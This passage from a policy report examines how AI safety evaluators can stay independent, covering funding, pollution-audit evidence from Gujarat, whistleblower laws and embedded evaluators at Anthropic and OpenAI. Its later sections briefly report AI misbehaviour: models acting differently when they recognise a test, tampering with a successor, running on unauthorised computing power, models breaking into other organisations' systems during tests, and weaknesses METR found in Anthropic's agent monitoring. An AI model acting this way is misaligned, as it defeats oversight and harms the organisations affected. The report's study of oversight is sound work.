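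US law goes further for publicly traded companies. If an auditor formally reports to the board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the commission by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. When an auditor leaves for any reason, the company must disclose recent disagreements with it over accounting or the scope of the audit, and the auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

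Under these rules, an auditor can't leave quietly and let the client find someone more agreeable, but an AI evaluator can. If SecureBio quit an assessment, the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone why, and a confidentiality agreement might forbid SecureBio from telling the next evaluator.

The accountants' rules apply when a client may be breaking the law, so they would still have done little for most of the objectors described so far. Releasing a model with a weak filter may be reckless without being illegal. Sama's objection to collecting illegal images is the closest match. Accountants who can't get enough evidence can also issue a disclaimer of opinion, a recognised statement that they can't reach a conclusion. Apollo did much the same with Claude Opus 4.6, but no professional rule established how seriously Anthropic or its customers should take it.

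### What a licence adds

A licensing body can bar unqualified people from a job, investigate complaints, and revoke the licences of those who break the rules. It also strengthens a practitioner's position against a client. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can tell the client that approving them could end their career, and the client knows that any other licensed accountant would face the same risk.

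AI evaluators have no such body. NPR reported in September 2026 that they work without a uniform set of rules. California has taken a first step. That month Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. A registry shows who the evaluators are, but it works as a licence only if the state can refuse to list someone or remove them, and if evaluators lose work when they are removed.

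*Qualified Medical Evaluators and the Medical-Legal Process in California Workers' Compensation* (2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes how California certifies the doctors who examine injured workers in compensation disputes, decides whether to reappoint them and runs the process that assigns them to cases. The state also helps discipline them and sets rates for their reports. The employer or its insurer generally pays, which shows that a party with an interest in the result can fund an evaluation without hand-picking the evaluator. In five of the 17 other states that RAND reviewed, only the defence can choose the doctor, which is closer to how AI developers choose their evaluators.

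Licensing has drawbacks in a field this young. Evaluators have no agreed method for deciding whether a model is safe, so a licensing body could end up enforcing outdated tests on new models. It might also exclude the small organisations and unusual experts who find problems that others miss. Nor does a licence give evaluators the courage to act on what they find. Arthur Andersen employed licensed accountants but still failed to act on signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which was paying it millions in consulting fees while it audited the company's accounts.

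### Who pays for evaluations now

METR takes no payment from developers. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it also refuses donations from employees of the companies it evaluates, and that it announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. With that much money, METR does not depend financially on any one developer's goodwill, but it would find it much harder to replace the access a developer gives it.

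SecureBio decides case by case whether to take payment for an assessment. It asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost, accepts no payment for other assessments, and discloses in its public reports which were paid for. This lets it do more work when donations are short. But if a company pays one year and not the next, SecureBio may not be able to keep as many staff, even if no payment ever depends on a result.

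Transluce's policy allows it to accept money from developers, but it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. It also accepts donations from developers' employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%. These were personal gifts without conditions, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. Still, if it reported that Anthropic's next model was dangerous, it would be criticising the employer of people who had provided nearly a third of its income.

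Donations from outsiders raise doubts too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members depend on charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman adds that donors may own stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose those stakes. Such donors could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while someone who fears a catastrophe might be more impressed by alarming ones. These are reasons to want disclosure, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a finding.

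### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. That would be roughly $10 million a year for a company investing $19 billion and $50 million for one investing $100 billion, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

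The fund would also limit how long an assessor could work with one company. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Developers would no longer hire assessors under this plan, so a developer that disliked SecureBio's conclusion about the virus couldn't punish SecureBio by hiring someone else next time.

Much depends on who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could bring the companies together and provide the first money. This is practical because the companies have the money, but a fund's founders often choose its managers and write its rules. If developers were free to leave, they could threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report. A law requiring them to contribute would remove that threat.

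The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes up the idea and proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also treat separating who pays from who evaluates as a central part of financial independence. None of these proposals has had a trial in AI, but a similar arrangement has had a very good trial in another field.

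### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of the 473 factories in their sample to use the new system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

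Under the new system, each factory got an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly. Other technical staff then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at some of the factories, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

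Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, which is good evidence that the old system, more than the auditors' characters, caused the false reports.

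Factories in the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) compared with the others. This effect is modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have achieved much less, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have stayed home and invented the numbers.

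### What carries over to AI

In the finding most relevant to AI, ordinary professionals gave false reports when the company they were checking chose and paid them, and much more accurate ones when it didn't. AI developers also choose their evaluators. Many of these evaluators take no fee, and several have published findings unfavorable to developers, so it would be unfair to conclude that they falsify their results. But an evaluator can soften a report without inventing anything, and METR and Redwood acknowledged pressure to do this at OpenAI.

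Back-checks might also work well, because a developer can give two evaluators identical copies of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A fund could pay a second organisation to repeat a random selection of SecureBio's tests with the same tools and settings. This would protect a truthful evaluator in a dispute, because the developer couldn't easily dismiss the same result from two teams. The repeat tests would have to be secure enough to keep dangerous biological information from spreading, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test could mislead both teams.

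Random assignment is harder because AI has a handful of leading developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations with different skills, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors who could all do the same chimney measurements. A lottery would be useless if it assigned hackers to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses, and for some biological risks there may be only one or two qualified organisations. A fund could still take the choice of evaluator away from developers, perhaps by rotating the suitable organisations or having two of them work on each model.

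The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, so the researchers could say exactly which reports were false. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how much help with a virus is too much. Back-checks could show that a model answered 80% of SecureBio's questions correctly, but not whether releasing it would be wrong, which is what an ethical objection is usually about.

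The factories in Gujarat had to let the auditors in, whereas AI developers mostly don't have to give evaluators access. A pooled fund could guarantee SecureBio's income after a damaging report on Anthropic, but Anthropic could still refuse to let SecureBio see its next model unless the fund, or a law, also controlled access.

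## Which laws protect a contracted evaluator who objects

Whistleblower laws forbid punishing people for reporting certain wrongs to certain recipients, but they mostly cover employees. A contracted evaluator usually isn't the developer's employee and may not be an employee at all. The law may therefore protect a developer's own safety researcher but not an outsider who runs the same tests on the same model.

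In a hypothetical case, a biologist in Oakland, California, works freelance at an hourly rate for an evaluation nonprofit. The nonprofit has agreed with a large developer to test an unreleased model, and she has signed the developer's NDA. The model gives her expert help with making a biological weapon. A week later, the developer announces that testing found no such help. She believes the announcement is false and wants to report it.

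### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

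*Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The biologist's finding meets this definition unless the same information is already publicly accessible, so she can accuse the developer of breaking the law as well as behaving badly.

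But SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors. Legislators removed that protection and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to satisfy the bill's opponents. If the developer tells the nonprofit never to send the biologist again, SB 53 gives her no claim against the developer.

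A covered employee who made the same discovery would have much more protection. Under the law's text on FindLaw, the developer couldn't use a contract to stop the employee from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. If the developer fired them, the employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the decision. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court could grant temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether the firing might scare other covered employees out of reporting problems.

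The fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law. A successful lawsuit could cost the developer much more than the retaliation fine.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency. It restrains "an employer, or any person acting on behalf of the employer" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024), so it doesn't help the biologist either. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Someone who tests a model for a few weeks would have a weaker argument. If the biologist were on the nonprofit's payroll, the statute should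 stop the nonprofit from punishing her, but the developer still wouldn't be her employer.

She can still make the report through the attorney general's hotline, which is open to anyone with information about a possible violation. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but if only four outsiders tested the model, the developer can easily guess who called.

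### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The same biologist would have much stronger protection in Paris. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through national laws, covers people who learn of a breach through their work. It expressly includes the self-employed, volunteers, and people working for contractors and subcontractors. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, the Directive also extends to family members. It can also cover an organisation connected with the whistleblower, such as the nonprofit.

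The Directive also prohibits the retaliation outsiders have most reason to fear, including blacklisting and early termination of a service contract. Once people show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, whoever harmed them must prove a legitimate reason for it. People may report internally or to the authorities, and may go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

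Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The biologist would therefore need to connect the announcement to a duty in the Act or in another EU law that the Directive covers. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to give regulators accurate information, but it does not ban false safety announcements as clearly as California's law does. Many of its duties also apply only to models on the EU market, and this model has not been released.

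Her location is a bigger obstacle. National courts in Europe grant remedies under the Directive, and they might have little power over a dispute between a Californian freelancer and an American developer, even if the developer sells its models in France.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former independent contractors as well as employees. But it would restrain only an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the individual for work. The nonprofit pays the biologist, so the bill would stop the nonprofit from dropping her for making a report, but it probably wouldn't stop the developer from retaliating.

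Under this definition, the GPT-4 testers whom OpenAI paid about $100 an hour would have had protection against OpenAI. Labenz, who did the same work unpaid, would not have had it unless a court treated his early access as compensation. A rater would have protection against the vendor or staffing firm that paid them, but it is unclear whether they would have it against Google.

The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law. It protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law, and failures to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Because SB 53 is a state law, the biologist would do better to report the danger than the false announcement. She could go to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager. If the nonprofit retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary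 of Labor, and sue in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her work back, double back pay and compensation. She could not waive these rights by contract.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative but want to close several of these gaps. They would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose written contract lets it influence that person's paid or unpaid work. That would cover the biologist, and probably Labenz if he had signed such an agreement. They would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, and drop the bill's wording about an appropriate response because, they argue, it would let a developer defend itself by pointing to any response,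 however cosmetic.

They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that protects people who report fraud against shareholders, as a warning about narrow definitions. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. FMR* that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors. The ruling is a useful precedent, but the workers in that case accused their own employer of retaliating, while the biologist also needs protection from her employer's client.

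The federal bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. There was no sign in early December that it had become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

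Another bill may overtake it. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that combined independent safety audits with whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, but it isn't clear whether the bill would protect the auditors.

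### Two federal rules that cover any individual

A developer could sue an evaluator whose report to the authorities contains trade secrets, but a federal law, section 1833(b) of Title 18, removes much of that risk. According to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, no individual is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

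This law covers "an individual", so it doesn't matter who employs the biologist or whether anyone pays her. Employers also have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and for this purpose contractors and consultants count as employees. An employer that leaves it out can't recover legal fees or punitive damages if it later sues the person who signed the agreement over trade secrets.

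SB 53 therefore helps the biologist indirectly, though it doesn't protect her from retaliation. It makes the developer's false statement illegal, which gives her a suspected violation to report. She could give her test results in confidence to a lawyer or California's attorney general, and the developer couldn't win a trade-secret case against her for it.

The immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to hospitals or newspapers. In an American statute, those officials presumably don't include the European Commission. The nonprofit may not be able to rely on the immunity, because it protects "an individual" and an organisation isn't obviously one. The immunity also doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so the developer might still sue the biologist under her NDA. A court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had reported lawbreaking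 to the attorney general, but she would still have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding an individual's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, counts even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement as impeding.

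The SEC has applied this rule outside employment. It settled charges against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their own clients from reporting violations, according to the National Law Review. The commentator there wondered whether the SEC had authority to go that far, but later reported in the same publication that a federal court in New York had rejected a challenge to the rule's reach.

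Rule 21F-17 would help the biologist only if the developer's announcement might have misled investors. That's plausible if the developer was raising money at the time, since investors would want to know that its next model could expose it to lawsuits or a ban. According to Legal 500, the SEC has charged two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI, though those claims didn't concern safety. The rule would let her talk to the SEC, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to work with her again.

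### The laws compared

| Law | Outsiders it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy or protection | Result for the Oakland biologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No contractors, subcontractors or unpaid testers | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | For covered employees: lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | No protection |
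| California Labor Code 1102.5 | None, unless a court treats them as employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to act | For employees: damages and legal fees; $10,000 penalty | Probably no protection |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Freelancers, volunteers, workers for contractors and subcontractors | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | National courts; the other side must disprove retaliation | Probably none in California, much more in Paris |
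| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Paid contractors and subcontractors, against whoever pays them; probably not unpaid testers | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to danger | Regulators, attorney general, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | If passed, protection from the nonprofit but probably not the developer |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, paid or not | Suspected violations of law | US officials or a lawyer, in confidence; sealed court filings | Immunity from trade-secret claims | Can report safely as far as trade secrets go, but can still lose the work |
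| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual, paid or not | Possible securities violations | SEC staff | SEC action against anyone who impedes the report | Useful if the announcement may have misled investors |

The biologist should probably see a lawyer first and then make a confidential report to California's attorney general. She would have a good defence if the developer sued her over its secrets, but almost no protection if it stopped hiring her as a tester.

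### When the conduct is lawful but seems wrong

Now suppose the developer tells the truth. It announces that the model can help with a biological weapon, adds a filter that stops most such requests, and releases the model. The biologist thinks this is indefensible, but the developer may have broken no law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but doesn't prescribe how strict the framework must be, so a company can comply by following a lax one.

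Most whistleblower laws don't protect a contracted evaluator who objects. In a June 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary protections were inadequate because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

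SB 53 partly closes this gap by protecting covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the developer has broken no law. LawAI considers the threshold too high. An employee who foresees 49 deaths may have no protection, and the same is true of one who foresees hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a serious danger to one person. Even a protected report may not achieve much, since California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

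The federal bill would go further by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken, which LawAI regards as the bill's most important feature. But that protection would cover only substantial and specific dangers to public safety, so it would leave out some ethical objections. A rater who thinks a model should never repeat a slur isn't describing such a danger, and neither were the Sora testers who objected to unpaid work and to OpenAI's control over their clips.

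There are good reasons to limit which disclosures the law protects. If it protected every disclosure that an evaluator sincerely thought right, an NDA would bind only people who agreed with the developer, and developers would stop admitting outsiders they didn't already trust. Courts would also have to judge whether a moral view was reasonable. Danger is a better test, since a court can hear evidence about how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect. But that test would not protect an evaluator who objects to deception, cruelty or exploitation that endangers nobody.

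Legislators can also turn an ethical complaint into a legal one by changing what developers must do. In 2022, OpenAI's staff wouldn't tell Labenz whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release. SB 53 now makes large developers publish how they set risk thresholds and how they use the results when deciding whether to release a model. A large developer that published no such plan today would be breaking the law. Its employees could report it, and an outside tester in Labenz's position could too, but at their own risk.

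The right to refuse a task would be similarly limited. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. That would protect an American contractor who refused to collect images of child sexual abuse, but not one who refused to write racist messages for a filter, because writing them is generally legal.

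### The contract that never comes

Retaliation is hard to prove even when a company fires someone. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Still, she lost her job on a known date and for a stated reason, so her lawyer could ask who decided to dismiss her, when they decided, and how the company had treated other people accused of the same thing.

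An evaluator who isn't invited back may have none of these protections. No law generally requires a developer to offer a freelancer another contract, and the developer can easily give an innocent reason for not doing so, such as needing a chemist for the next model or running out of budget. Evidence of the real reason would be in the developer's messages, and the evaluator may not know there was a next project, as in OpenAI's standing network of testers.

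Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would help an employee whose boss acts in anger, but it would do much less for a tester who usually hears from a developer twice a year, because the developer could let the 90 days pass.

Even if the evaluator wins, a court will find it hard to remedy the harm. An employee's lost wages are fairly easy to calculate, and the employer can give the employee the job back. A freelancer has to persuade the court that more work would have come, and how much. An unpaid tester has lost no wages. METR, which takes no payment, would mainly lose access to unreleased models. A judge could perhaps order a developer to restore that access, but would then have to decide which models it covers, how long it lasts and which staff get it.

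Retaliation against an organisation also harms people who made no report. If the nonprofit loses its access because of the biologist's complaint, her colleagues lose their project too. The nonprofit therefore has a reason to discourage her from complaining, even if the developer threatens no one. The EU Directive goes further than the American laws because it can protect the organisation as well as the person. But the organisation would still have to prove that it lost something it could otherwise have expected to get.

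### A safe harbor for testing released models

People who test public models without a contract face a different problem, because the terms of service often forbid such testing. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testing within agreed limits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise one. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, lost access to Midjourney several times after showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Most of their other evidence came from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research, so they couldn't measure how many others had avoided it.

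One of the two parts of their proposal is a legal safe harbor, under which a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The developer agrees to treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and not to claim that they illegally bypassed its technical protections. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

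A developer can suspend a researcher's account without suing the researcher, so the technical safe harbor protects access. Under it, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and not to restrict research because it might hurt the company. The developer also offers an independent review of applications, a transparent appeal against suspensions, and reinstatement for researchers it has wrongly penalised.

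Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals will claim to be researchers by arguing that the legal promise depends on how people behave. Someone who used a model to hurt others, or published a dangerous exploit at once, would have broken the rules and lost the protection. This works well for lawsuits, which come later, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer watching someone ask for nerve-agent recipes has to decide immediately whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, but they admit that developers might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics.

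A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution. Asking an image generator for illegal pictures may be a crime even if it's done to test the filter, so governments would have to create that part of the safe harbor.

Contracted evaluators gain little from this proposal because it covers only publicly released models. The Oakland biologist could use it after the launch to test the public version, report her findings, and publish them once the waiting period ended. It wouldn't release her from the NDA that covers her earlier results.

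After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI quickly extended its safe harbor from ordinary security research to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained ambiguous. At that time, Anthropic and Meta reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding shouldn't judge the researcher who made it. Bug bounties like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5 also invite people to break safeguards, but only for a purpose the company has chosen. It isn't clear that any major developer has adopted both parts of the proposal in full.

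### Rules that require outside evaluators

Some newer rules make developers use outside evaluators. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, which commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", though the developer still appoints the evaluator.

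That commitment doesn't itself protect an evaluator who objects, but the Code's measure on monitoring models after release comes closer. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. This resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. But the measure covers models on the market, so the biologist, whose model was still unreleased, couldn't rely on it.

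Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the act that contains these duties. As Charnock and colleagues describe these two provisions, neither protects the auditor from retaliation.

A yearly audit requirement gives an auditor some bargaining power, because a developer that needs an audit by December can't easily lose its auditor in November. But if the developer may choose a different auditor the following year, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be agreeable, as the factory auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment. The Illinois audit also concerns compliance, so an auditor who thinks a developer has followed its published framework but is still about to release something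 dangerous would have to report that the company complied.

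## Evaluators inside the developer, and routes for unresolved concerns

Annual audits, which Illinois will require, come after the developer has made most of its decisions. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. They can object while a model is still in training and raise the objection directly with the engineers who could act on it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor.

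### METR's pilot at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. METR employee David Rein spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and had staff answer his questions throughout, according to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*.

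Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. One bug left part of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for having evaluators do this work inside the developer. METR didn't think any of the weaknesses severely undermined Anthropic's major claims.

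METR's public report describes no formal process for escalating a problem that Anthropic refused to fix, though the two organisations may have agreed on one privately. The quick repair doesn't show what would have happened in a dispute, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to defend a bug. A repair that meant halting a training run would have been a harder test. The pilot was also a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned, so METR couldn't count on returning to check the repairs. The report also doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor flags something, such as whether a person reviews the flag in time to act on it.

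### The Frontier Risk Report

METR was meanwhile running a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents used inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm there. Between February 16 and March 16, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire, and their answers included information that wasn't in their public documents.

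METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May. According to METR, the companies could redact their non-public information but had no editorial control, and METR didn't need their approval to publish. The private reports let METR show each company evidence that it might have to leave out of the public one.

Working with four companies also let METR compare them. For example, it found that they differed in how thoroughly they tracked the computing power used internally. This matters because an agent with unauthorised computing power could keep running without anyone knowing. An evaluator embedded at only one developer could report poor tracking there, but couldn't say whether others did better.

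### The pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

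Both developers also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

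By early December the two companies had announced the following arrangements for embedded evaluators. (SecureBio also reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, on narrower terms.)

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no veto on publication; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, model behaviour | Anthropic pays; details of access and reporting unsettled in October |
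| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; unpaid; no publication about internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, only preliminarily agreed |
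| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The other developers that signed the White House accord don't seem to have announced anything comparable. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how independent reviews should work.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds model architecture because METR's staff may also work with other developers, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going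 rogue* reported that METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Faculty's position is more awkward. According to Clubic, Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is funding Faculty's work directly, and since December 2025 it has run a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's owner. In their open letter, the evaluators ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but if it criticised Anthropic harshly, it would endanger its parent company's partnership as well as its own contract.

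### OpenAI's terms

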